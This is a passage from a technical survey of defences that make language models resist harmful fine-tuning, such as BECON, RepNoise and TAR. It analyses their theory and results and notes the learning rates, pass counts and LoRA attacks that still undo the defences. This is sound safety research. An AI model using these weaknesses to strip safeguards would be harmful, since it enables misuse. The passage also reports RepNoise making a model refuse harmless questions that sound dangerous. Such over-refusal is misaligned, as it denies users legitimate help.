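The other two terms are proxies for the smallest and largest singular values of the Hessian, which take far too much computation to find for a language model. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and computes the average gradient g_k of each. A batch of 16 gives four groups at the default group size of 4. If G is the matrix with these gradients as its columns, GGᵀ approximates the Hessian on that batch up to a constant factor. The largest singular value of GGᵀ is at least max‖g_k‖², and its smallest non-zero one is at most min‖g_k‖². Lengthening the longest group gradient therefore pushes the largest singular value up, and shortening the shortest pushes the smallest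 down. BECON estimates the gradient of each squared length from two nearby gradients, much as Booster does.

A matrix built from four gradients gives a very coarse picture of the curvature. It has at most four non-zero singular values, whereas the Hessian has one for every trainable weight, and LoRA alone trains millions. A more direct check was possible in Qwen3-0.6B because the model is small, and it gives the method some support. The largest singular value rose and the smallest fell during BECON's training, but the check covered only one LoRA module in the last block.

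### Two aims that pull against each other

BECON's plateau term shrinks the harmful gradient, while its last term lengthens the longest of the four group gradients. The two terms conflict because BECON computes the group gradients on the actual harmful answers, so their average is the harmful gradient of the whole batch. Lengthening one group gradient therefore tends to lengthen the harmful gradient too.

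Both aims can succeed if the groups disagree. Suppose the four gradients lie along one line, with values 3, −1.5, −1.5 and 0. Their average is zero, so the loss is flat only on average across the batch. The largest squared length is 9 and the smallest is 0, which is what the curvature terms reward. An attacker who trained on examples whose gradients agree would find a much steeper loss. None of BECON's reported attacks selects examples this way, so this possible failure remains a conjecture.

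The conflict comes partly from a shortcut in computing GGᵀ. In theory, GGᵀ should use gradients on answers sampled from the model itself, and the group gradients then no longer average to the harmful gradient. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also tested this version and found harmful scores within 1.7 points of the original, so the direct conflict doesn't seem to affect results much in the standard test. The default settings also give the plateau more weight, with λ₁ at 5 and λ₂ and λ₃ at 0.1.

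### Results in hosted fine-tuning

In BECON's main result, from the standard test on GSM8K, the harmful score after the attack was 3.72%, compared with 23.94% for ordinary safety training. The paper used separate examples for immunization, attack and evaluation because the datasets in earlier work overlapped. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, in percent, including scores for BECON with some of its terms removed.

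| Defence | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 |
| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 |
| BECON, curvature terms only | 12.49 | 13.59 | 20.13 |
| BECON, plateau term only | 13.07 | 15.93 | 10.40 or 8.92 |
| BECON | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 |
| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The paper's main ablation uses only GSM8K, where the curvature terms alone achieve little and the plateau term provides most of the benefit. The paper takes this as support for its theory that curvature needs a plateau beside it. On the other two datasets, however, the curvature terms alone do slightly better than the plateau term alone, and on AG News adding the plateau term changes nothing. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the curvature terms alone beat the full method, at 3.05% against 4.77%. So the curvature terms contribute something, but the claim that both parts are necessary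 rests heavily on one dataset. The plateau term's score on GSM8K is also uncertain, because the paper gives 10.40% in one place and 8.92% in another.

BECON had a lower harmful score than Booster, Vaccine, Lisa and ordinary safety training in eight of nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The exception was Qwen2-7B on GSM8K, where Booster scored 2.19% and BECON 2.48%. On GSM8K, BECON did better relative to Booster as the harmful share of the data grew. Booster was marginally ahead with 5% harmful examples, but with 25% it scored 13.49% and BECON 7.06%. BECON also kept harmful scores low when the harmful examples came from Qi and colleagues' collection instead of BeaverTails. At a harmful share of 10%, its scores were between 2.48% and 2.96%, compared with 11.30% to 15.79% for ordinary safety training.

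Antibody's scores are even lower. The two papers share a lead author, and their baseline scores match to two decimal places, so the comparison is probably fair. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares BECON only with the part of Antibody that acts before fine-tuning. A provider that runs the training can also reweight the user's examples, so it has little reason to rely on flattening alone.

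### Results when the attacker controls the training

BECON matters more for open releases, where nobody can reweight the data. In these tests, the attacker trained Llama-2-7B only on harmful examples, using LoRA and AdamW, with a default of five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The comparison includes TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, and RepNoise, which scrambles internal activations on harmful text. The table shows harmful scores, in percent, as the number of passes increases.

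| Passes | BECON | Booster | Vaccine | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 13.02 | 42.63 |
| 10 | 3.43 | 2.58 | 8.30 | 16.31 | 50.64 |
| 20 | 27.47 | 24.32 | 30.04 | 15.74 | 54.51 |
| 50 | 50.21 | 48.78 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 |
| 75 | 50.50 | 49.21 | 56.94 | 53.51 | 55.79 |
| 100 | 52.50 | 51.93 | 59.37 | 55.79 | 54.94 |

BECON almost completely blocks the default attack, but after 100 passes its score is 52.50%, close to those of the other defences. The paper acknowledges that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. It is hard to tell how large the slowdown is, because these tests include no model with ordinary safety training for comparison.

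Booster does better than BECON in every row except the first, but never by more than 3.15 points. BECON does better at five of the six learning rates tested, also by small margins. The curvature terms seem to add almost nothing to Booster's 2024 penalty in the setting where they should matter most.

Raising the learning rate also takes less compute than training for longer. With five passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵, BECON's score was already 34.33%, and at 10⁻³ it was 54.51%. If BECON had raised the curvature enough to limit the learning rate, training at 100 times the default should have become unstable. Instead, it produced a harmful model. These attacks aren't a clean test of the theory, because they used AdamW and the 2/σmax limit applies to plain gradient descent, but attackers do train this way.

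RepNoise beats BECON at 20 and 50 passes, and by a wide margin at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where it scored 9.63%. Much of this lead may be luck. The paper repeated two of these settings with three random seeds, and RepNoise won only on the first. At 20 passes, RepNoise scored 15.74%, 44.35% and 36.91%, while BECON stayed between 24.57% and 27.47%. On average, BECON did better at 20 passes (25.55% against 32.33%), and the two were about equal at the higher learning rate. The 50-pass run, where RepNoise led by about seven points, and the rest of the open-weight sweep used only one seed, though BECON's scores varied little in the repeated runs.

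BECON's use of LoRA is a further reason for doubt. BECON trains LoRA matrices B and A during immunization and merges them into the weights before release. If M is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to a layer's full weight matrix, the gradients for B and A are MAᵀ and BᵀM, and BECON makes only these small. An attacker starts with new matrices or trains all the weights, so the attack uses other parts of M, which the method doesn't force to be small.

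The paper's attacks on all the weights are therefore an important check. With 100 harmful examples, BECON's score never rose above 5.87%, so the protection carries over to some extent. But these attacks were mild, since five passes over 100 examples in batches of 16 make only about 35 steps, and the learning rate never exceeded 10⁻⁵, at which the default LoRA attack had also failed.

For its relearning tests, the paper unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with and without BECON's extra terms. Both versions began with about 26% accuracy on the WMDP questions, close to guessing. After three passes of relearning, accuracy rose to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. The protection is substantial, but the same caution applies here, because all these attacks used one learning rate, 10⁻⁵,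 and relearning speed can depend heavily on that choice.

### What the flattening costs

BECON lowers the model's general abilities somewhat. Compared with the base model, accuracy fell from 76.30% to 71.74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 58.96% to 55.26% on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Accuracy fell by only half a point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and rose from 38.94% to 42.54% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

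The model also remains trainable on harmless tasks, though not equally well on all of them. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 93.50% on SST2, compared with 93.90% for the base model, and it improved from 84.10% to 88.47% on AG News. On GSM8K it fell by about an eighth, from 18.17% to 15.97%. BECON may not have caused that drop. In the hosted tests, a model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.23% after fine-tuning on clean GSM8K data, so safety training on refusals seems to reduce mathematical ability more than the flattening does.

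Immunizing Llama-2-7B with BECON took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but it needed less memory, peaking at 60 gigabytes compared with 78 and 87 for the other two. A developer only has to run the immunization once per release.

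## Changing the internal representations that harmful training relies on

Booster and BECON penalize the harmful gradient regardless of how the model produces it. Other defences change the model's internal representations. The representation of a text consists of its activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving the text and producing the next word. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and for every word each layer turns a list of 4,096 activations into a new list.

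### Why the gradient depends on the representation

Take a layer that multiplies its input activations h by a weight matrix W, giving z = Wh. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient with respect to W for one word is δhᵀ, and its length is ‖δ‖‖h‖. After a training step on h, the layer's output for a different input h′ is

Wh′ − ηδ(hᵀh′)

so the step changes that output in proportion to the overlap hᵀh′. If the model represents two harmful questions similarly, training on one also changes its answer to the other. If the two representations are at right angles, this layer carries nothing over. Since a few harmful examples can undo refusals across many kinds of request, harmful questions probably overlap a great deal inside the model.

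### Vaccine trains refusals to survive perturbed activations

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on film reviews mixed with increasing shares of harmful examples. They ran the same safety data through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers had moved. Both this representation drift and the loss on refusals grew with the harmful share. They conjecture that the drift breaks the safeguards, but the evidence is only a correlation, and later work found that low representation drift does not ensure safety.

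Vaccine changes only the safety training, and it is meant for hosted fine-tuning. With R again for the refusal loss, it solves

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of R(θ, ε)

Here ε is a set of perturbations, one added to the output of each layer, and ρ limits their combined length. By a Taylor expansion, the most damaging perturbation for layer l is approximately

ε_l = ρ ∇_l R / ‖∇R‖

where ∇_l R is the gradient with respect to that layer's activations and ∇R joins the gradients of all layers. If two layers have gradients of length 3 and 4, the joint gradient has length 5, and with ρ = 2 the perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step takes two passes. One finds the perturbations, and the other adds them to the activations and updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

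To first order, the perturbation raises the refusal loss by ρ‖∇R‖, so Vaccine roughly minimizes R + ρ‖∇R‖. This flattens the refusal loss with respect to the activations, but the harmful loss can stay steep, as in the two-word example. The refusals can therefore withstand some change in the activations, but a longer attack can change the activations enough to overcome them.

The test results fit this reading. In hosted fine-tuning on partly harmful data, Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine gave harmful scores up to 9.8% lower than ordinary safety training, while accuracy on the user's task fell by at most 1.8%. Rosati and colleagues tried Vaccine against six attacks that used only harmful data. It lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.47 to 0.28 in the mildest attack but made no clear difference in the other five, even with ρ ten times as large.

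Perturbing every layer is also counterproductive. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) got a harmful score of 14.60% when they perturbed roughly the first 20 layers and 23.75% when they perturbed all 32. The last ten layers also had comparatively small gradients on harmful data. Their method therefore perturbs and trains only a few layers at each step, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to the length of the harmful gradient at each layer's activations. *Targeted Vaccine* reports harmful scores up to 8.19% lower than Vaccine's with about 32% less memory, so the method can run on consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes.

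### RepNoise scrambles the activations on harmful text

RepNoise, the defence from Rosati and colleagues that scrambles activations, is meant for models whose weights the attacker holds. It needs harmful questions that each come with both a harmful answer and a refusal, and it minimizes

S + μN − ν log A

- S is the ordinary loss on the harmless answers, which keeps the model useful and refusing.
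- N measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random noise. At every layer, RepNoise compares a batch of these activations with samples from a normal distribution, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and averages the results. It leaves out the question itself, so that the model can still understand what it is refusing.
- A is the loss on the harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase it. RepNoise computes this loss at every layer by feeding the layer's activations straight into the model's final word-prediction step. The logarithm keeps the term from dominating the others.

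The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z its representation and Y the model's output. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If the model computes Y from Z alone, then I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z), because processing Z further cannot add information about X. If Z were pure noise, independent of the text, the output would be independent of the text too. Raising the harmful loss is not enough to remove the information from Z, since a model can keep it in its activations and refuse only in its last layers.

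The inequality is sound, but RepNoise does not establish that its premise holds. Activations can look random as a batch even when each one still identifies the text that produced it, much as an encrypted file looks random to anyone without the key. RepNoise also scrambles only the part of each layer's output that the model then adds to the layer's input, so information can bypass the scrambled part. Finally, the inequality applies to one fixed set of weights, and an attacker changes the weights from the first training step.

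Rosati and colleagues also argue that minimizing I(X; Z) minimizes the probability that training will lead from the released weights θ_0 to harmful weights θ*. Their formula for this probability is the product of two factors. The first falls as the gradients along the path grow, which implies that a large harmful gradient hinders the attacker, but the one-step expansion shows that it speeds the attacker up. The second, exp(L(θ_0) − L(θ*)), grows when a defender raises the starting loss, but the proof requires it to shrink. The theory therefore gives RepNoise little support.

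The overlap formula suggests a simpler reason scrambling might work. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries typically overlap by only about 1/64 of their squared length. If harmful texts had representations like these, an attacker would have to teach the model each answer almost separately. This is a conjecture, and RepNoise's tests do not measure the overlap.

### How well RepNoise held up, and why depth matters

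The table shows average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, after one pass of fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on BeaverTails examples. In the last four rows, Rosati and colleagues froze some layers while applying the defence, but the attacker could still train every layer.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
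| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| S and ascent on the harmful loss, no noise | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| RepNoise, first ten layers frozen | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| RepNoise, layers 10–20 frozen | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| RepNoise, layers 20–31 frozen | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| RepNoise, last layer frozen | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

RepNoise never scored above 0.13 in the six main attacks. It had trained on the same examples that the attacker used, but that mattered little, since a version attacked with 5,000 unseen examples scored 0.12 at most. Scores on general benchmarks fell by two points or less, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. The defence did make the model overcautious, as it fully complied with 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 88% for the original.

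Early layers matter most to the defence. With the first ten frozen, it failed completely, and in the mildest attack the model did worse than with no defence. An attacker may be able to reuse whatever representation the early layers still provide and retrain only the later ones, which would explain this result. The result also agrees with *Targeted Vaccine*, where perturbing the last layers did not help. However, one entry in the table doesn't fit this pattern, since freezing only the last layer raised one score to 0.67, while freezing the last twelve raised it only to 0.13.

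That entry may be luck, because RepNoise's results vary greatly with the random seed. In the strongest of the six attacks, with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, it scored about 0.12 with the usual seed but 0.75 and 0.77 with two others. It also failed, with a score of 0.78, when the defence was applied for two passes instead of one. Even with the favourable seed, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ produced a harmful model. Some of the low scores also came from models that had stopped writing fluently.

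How well the defence works also depends on the kind of harm. After RepNoise training on BeaverTails, the mildest attack with toxic text raised the toxicity score to 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model.

There is also no good evidence that RepNoise works by removing information. Rosati and colleagues also tried their activation classifier on defended models. Its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower on the version used in the main tests than on the original model, which could be due to chance. A version with a much larger value for one of the loss weights lowered the classifier's accuracy more clearly, but it resisted attack less well, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.12 for the main version. The classifier is only a rough guide, but these results don't suggest that removing more information increases resistance.

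Rosati and colleagues also applied RepNoise to a Llama 2 model that had never had safety training. This lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack. After three of the attacks, the score rose to between 0.63 and 0.73, so the model could still quickly learn to write harmful text.

### A suppressed output can leave the gradient intact

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on this difference. It uses the example of a tiny network whose forbidden ability is A = wv, where v is the strength of an internal feature and w is the weight that turns the feature into output. The attacker wants A to be 1 and minimizes ½(wv − 1)². One defender only suppresses the output, setting w to 0 and leaving v at 1. Another sets w to 0 but also reduces v to 0.1. Both models output 0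 and have a harmful loss of 0.5.

The two models could not be distinguished by a test at release. The gradient with respect to w is −1 for the model with the strong feature and −0.1 for the model with the weak one. After one step, their abilities are η and 0.01η. The weak feature cuts the attacker's gain a hundredfold because the gradient is ten times smaller and the new w multiplies a feature that is ten times weaker.

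This advantage shrinks as the attack continues, because once w is above zero, training strengthens v too. With plain gradient descent and η = 0.01, the ability reaches 0.5 after about 60 steps with the strong feature and about 300 with the weak one. The attack therefore takes about five times as many steps with the weak feature, although the first gain is a hundred times smaller. The surface has negative curvature here, so the gradient grows during the attack.

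Li and colleagues prove a bound for models in general. Let C limit how fast the ability A can change as the weights move, and let Πg be the part of the harmful gradient that lies in directions affecting A. Then

A(θ − ηg) − A(θ) ≤ ηC‖Πg‖ + O(η²)

Ordinary unlearning makes A(θ) small but does not limit ‖Πg‖. This bound is more useful to a defender than the classical convergence result because it limits what the attacker gains. But it covers only one short step, and the tiny network shows that the first step can be a poor predictor of the three-hundredth step.

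They then tested the idea on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on the questions and answers for 180 authors and held out 20. For each held-out author, the defender got four facts and the attacker got eight different ones. They measured extraction strength, which is the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without error when given all the preceding words.

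One defender used NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of chosen answers. Extraction strength on the attacker's facts rose from 0.112 at release to 0.326 after ten passes of training on them. With RMU, which disrupts activations on the chosen material, extraction strength rose from 0.032 to 0.257. The RMU model started much lower but gained slightly more, so a low score at release did not mean the model would learn less. Neither model had trained on these facts before the attack, so the test measures new learning rather than recovery of hidden knowledge.

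A defender can partly predict where such learning will happen. Li and colleagues trained a disposable copy of the original model for one pass on the defender's facts and ranked the channels (the individual units in the feed-forward layers) by how much their activations changed. They then trained the original on the attacker's facts and ranked the channels again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.617, which was positive in all 24 layers.

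Blocking every update to the top 10% of predicted channels cut the attacker's gain by 24.35%, more than blocking the same number of random channels did. Updates to these channels therefore contribute to the gain, but about three quarters of it remained when they were blocked. Blocking updates also requires interfering with the attacker's training, which a defender can't do after an open release.

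### Gradient-Sealed Unlearning pushes gates into a flat region

Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, tries to get a similar effect from the released weights alone. In Llama and Qwen models, each feed-forward channel has a gate. It computes a number u from its input h, called the pre-activation, and passes it through the function φ(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), known as SiLU. The gradient for the gate's weights is

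c φ′(u) h

where c collects the factors from the rest of the network. The slope φ′ is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9. Pushing u far below zero therefore removes most of the gradient through that gate. It also nearly silences the channel, so the method has to choose channels that harmless text can spare.

To choose them, the method trains a disposable copy on examples from the forbidden domain and finds the gates whose pre-activations rise most. In the detailed tests it kept the top 5% of channels in two or four layers. It then discards the copy and trains the original model with three terms. One lowers the probability of forbidden answers, one preserves harmless performance, and the seal penalty averages

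max(0, u − τ)²

over the chosen gates. With the threshold τ at −4, a gate at −1 adds 9 to the average and a gate at −5 adds nothing. All this takes only ordinary gradients.

The main tests cover WMDP and TOFU. For WMDP, the defender and the attacker used different documents, and the table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy after 125 attack steps. For TOFU, it shows extraction strength after five passes. All figures are percentages, and the best other method is the lowest-scoring of eight. NPO+SAM adds sharpness-aware minimization to NPO, and ILU is another unlearning method designed to survive fine-tuning.

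| Test | No defence | Best other method | Gradient-Sealed Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 65.36 | 34.83 (RMU) | 34.13 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 43.83 | 31.08 (NPO) | 30.23 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B, different facts | 16.33 | 12.93 (ILU) | 12.40 |
| TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B, different facts | 90.92 | 92.90 (RMU) | 92.85 |
| TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B, same facts | 90.92 | 48.08 (NPO+SAM) | 45.08 |

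Gradient-Sealed Unlearning ranks first or second in 34 of the 36 TOFU comparisons, but its leads are small. On WMDP's biosecurity questions it beats RMU by 0.7 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a score on 1,273 questions, and RMU did slightly better over the first 75 steps. Sealing the gates therefore added little on WMDP to what suppressing the output had already achieved. Every result comes from a single run, and the main TOFU results seem to use settings chosen separately for each metric.

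The WMDP attack was also mild, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The RMU-treated Llama model in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* relearned quickly at a slightly higher rate. The model and attack were different, but this result suggests that RMU's 34.83% reflects a weak attack.

On TOFU, the benefit depends heavily on what the defender knows in advance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the defence halved extraction strength when the defender had trained on the same facts as the attacker, but gave no protection when the defender had trained on other facts about the same authors. Even with the same facts, the attacked model reached 96.11% at some point within ten passes while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

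### Did sealing slow the attacker down?

In Qwen3.5-2B, the seal is only partial. The theory requires the chosen gates to have slopes near zero, but on the attacker's facts their average absolute slope fell only from 0.400 to 0.308, a reduction of less than a quarter, and only about 3% of the pre-activations lay below −4. Ten passes of attack brought the slope back up to 0.374.

Extraction strength rose from 3.38% to 5.38% in the sealed model during this attack, and from 6.02% to 6.87% in the undefended model. The sealed model stayed lower throughout but gained 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for the undefended one. Its whole advantage was present at release, and output suppression would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues accept that the comparison does not show slower learning. Without the seal penalty, the final score was 5.75%, so the penalty had some effect, but that model had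 also started higher, at 4.61%. The attack was so weak that the undefended model hardly learned anything, and a stronger one might show the differences between the methods more clearly.

Sealed models can still be trained on harmless material. After two passes over economics texts, three small sealed models had losses within 0.005 of those of the same models without the defence. Li and colleagues attacked only one of the models after this harmless training, and its extraction strength ended at 5.06%, compared with 6.50% without the defence.

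All the attacks trained every weight with AdamW, at learning rates that did not vary with the defence. AdamW is a reasonable choice against a defence that shrinks gradients, but Li and colleagues tried no other optimizer and no LoRA attack, and they did not search for the learning rate that works best against a sealed model. In the tiny network, an attacker facing the weak feature could remove most of the fivefold delay by taking larger steps.

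## Training against simulated attacks and steering them towards collapse

The first step of an attack can be a poor guide to the rest, as the tiny network in the previous section showed. A developer can simulate a long attack to find out how it will end. Several defences do this during safety training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack ends badly for the attacker.

### Two loops and a shortcut

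The inner loop imitates the attacker. It starts from the current weights θ_0 and takes K steps of gradient descent on the harmful loss:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η ∇L(θ_k)

In the outer loop, the developer evaluates the attacked weights θ_K with a loss F that is low when the attack has failed, then changes θ_0 to lower F. A further term preserves performance on harmless text. Booster is a version of this with only one inner step.

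The outer loop needs to know how a change in θ_0 affects F(θ_K). By the chain rule, the gradient is

(I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) … (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇F(θ_K)

where H_k is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step k and I is the identity matrix. Each factor describes how one attack step stretches or shrinks a small change in the weights. Software can multiply by these factors without writing out a Hessian, but it has to work backwards through the attack, so it needs the weights from every step. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 64 steps take up about a terabyte, and every outer update needs a new calculation.

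The usual shortcut is a first-order approximation, which drops the product and treats ∇F(θ_K) as the gradient at θ_0. This assumes that shifting the start of the attack shifts its end by the same amount. In the valley from the section on gradient descent, with η = 0.005, a shift of 1 along the floor is still 0.997 after 64 steps. A shift of 1 up the steep side halves at every step, so almost nothing remains. The approximation counts both shifts in full, so it can favour changes that an attacker undoes within a few steps.

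### Early versions

The idea is older than the attacks on chat models. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to make chosen harmful tasks require so much data or computation to learn that an attacker would rather train a model from scratch. Their tests also let the attacker search over training settings and keep the best result, a standard that many later tests do not meet.

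Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the algorithm behind "self-destructing" models, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and tries to keep the loss on the harmful task high throughout. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a BERT-style model (an older type of language model) from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial training, without a simulated attack, did little to hinder the attacker. Despite the name, the aim was to make the harmful task hard to learn, not necessarily to break the model.

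SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues published in 2024, applied a similar idea to image classifiers and small image generators. It alternates between updates that suppress learning on restricted data and updates that preserve ordinary performance.

Neither method carried over easily to large language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted both to Llama-3-8B. With their version of SOPHON, the model scored 23% to 27% on MMLU, close to guessing. With their version of MLAC, it scored 36% to 49%, but after fine-tuning attacks it answered 50.6% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. A competing team made these adaptations, so they may not show the older methods at their best.

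### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues propose Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which has two stages. The first adds an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, they train the model to represent each token (a word or part of a word) of hazardous text as a fixed random vector, while a second loss term preserves its ability to process harmless text. This safeguard alone lowered biosecurity accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

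The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks, minimizing

λ F(attack(θ)) + Q(θ)

averaged over several attackers. Q combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's activations away from where the first stage left them.

For F, MLAC uses the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, and that loss has no upper limit. If the harmful loss is 1,000 after the first of 64 steps and zero after the others, the average is still 15.6. Training can therefore score well by raising the loss only at the start of the attack, even though the attacker soon brings it back down. Tamirisa and colleagues saw this in practice, with the loss rising sharply in the first few inner steps and staying low later.

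For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximize entropy after the simulated attack. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p_i, the entropy is

−Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is highest, at log 128,256 or about 11.76, when all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely. No step can contribute more than that, so a high average requires high entropy at most of the steps. With this loss, training eventually thwarted the simulated attacker along the whole path.

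The upper limit can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison had already capped the attacker's loss. Another difference is that confident nonsense gives a high loss but low entropy, so only maximising entropy pushes the model towards having no preference between tokens. Even when all tokens are equally likely, the attacker still has a slope to follow, because the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the model's raw scores has length about 1, compared with 1.41 for the confident refusal in the earlier two-word example. A plateau must therefore come mainly from the scores responding little to changes in the weights.

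The simulated attackers trained every weight for 64 steps with AdamW, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. The biosecurity defence used six attackers, which trained on two hazardous datasets and on a sequence of harmless text followed by hazardous text. TAR uses the first-order approximation. To save more computation, it treats points along one 64-step path as attacks of different lengths and evaluates F at only some of them, for example every fourth. Training took 750 outer updates on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

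### The original TAR results

The test used 26 attacks on biosecurity and 24 each on chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and two in each domain used LoRA. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP questions before and after the attacks, averaged over all of them. General accuracy is measured on MMLU subjects outside the protected domain, before any attack.

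| Domain | No defence | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | General accuracy, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These results were much better than those of any other method in the comparison, and the attacks were about eight times as long as the simulated ones. As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulation from 8 to 64 steps, the harmful loss stayed high for longer in a 1,000-step attack. This is good evidence that a long simulation gives protection that a single step would not.

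The average overstates TAR's robustness, though, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. Two of the 26 biosecurity attacks trained on harmless text alone. Four others used stochastic gradient descent or Adadelta at learning rates suited to AdamW, so they probably barely changed the weights. TAR was also less reliable against LoRA and some learning rates outside the simulated range. Other researchers later tested these weaknesses more rigorously.

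During development, an attack combining harmless and hazardous text raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attacker to the simulation, accuracy under the same attack reached only 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a weakness, but only after someone has found it, and attackers can take as long as they like to look for another once a model is openly released.

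TAR lowered general accuracy by about 10.6 points on average, far more than RMU did. For the biosecurity model, a lower λ raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5% but weakened the defence, raising biosecurity accuracy after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. The model could still learn harmless material. After two passes over economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity accuracy rose by only two points.

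For refusals, TAR replaces entropy with a loss that rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. The results were much weaker. After fine-tuning on 541 harmful conversations, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, TAR made the model easier to misuse, as these prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time with it and 14.7% without it.

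### Replacing the simulated attacker with a network

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) avoids the inner loop by training a second network to produce attacks. This hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a LoRA patch for a chosen layer. Training alternates between two steps. First the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make harmful answers more likely than refusals, then the model learns to give refusals the higher probability even with the patch in place. A separate loss, computed without the patch, preserves harmless abilities.

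One run of the hypernetwork takes far less compute than 64 steps of fine-tuning, and the developer can differentiate through it exactly. But its patches don't necessarily resemble the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. It can generate a different patch for every prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for all of them. Resistance to such patches therefore doesn't imply resistance to hundreds of training steps.

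Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on data that were 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 7.4% with AntiDote, 9.6% with Booster, 29.0% with TAR and 38.6% with ordinary safety training. Booster simulates only a single step, but it came close to AntiDote on average and did slightly better on one of the models. It also did better in a separate test on GSM8K, with 6.5% against 8.8%. The mostly harmless training data resemble an attack on a hosted service, so the results are weaker evidence about the threat AntiDote is meant to address, an attacker who has the weights and can train on harmful data alone.

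### CTRAP makes the harmful step lead to "error"

When TAR kept biosecurity accuracy low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because the attacker then has to preserve the model's abilities. Other researchers aim mainly for such damage. They let the attacker lower the harmful loss but design the defence to make the model drift in the process, with the aim of leaving it useless.

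Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing selected knowledge can't be enough, because a model with its general abilities intact will soon learn the harmful task again. Their defence therefore targets those general abilities. Let C be the collapse loss, which is the average of

−log p("error" | preceding text)

over ordinary dialogues. It is low when the model predicts the word "error" at every position, whatever came before. During safety training, CTRAP minimizes

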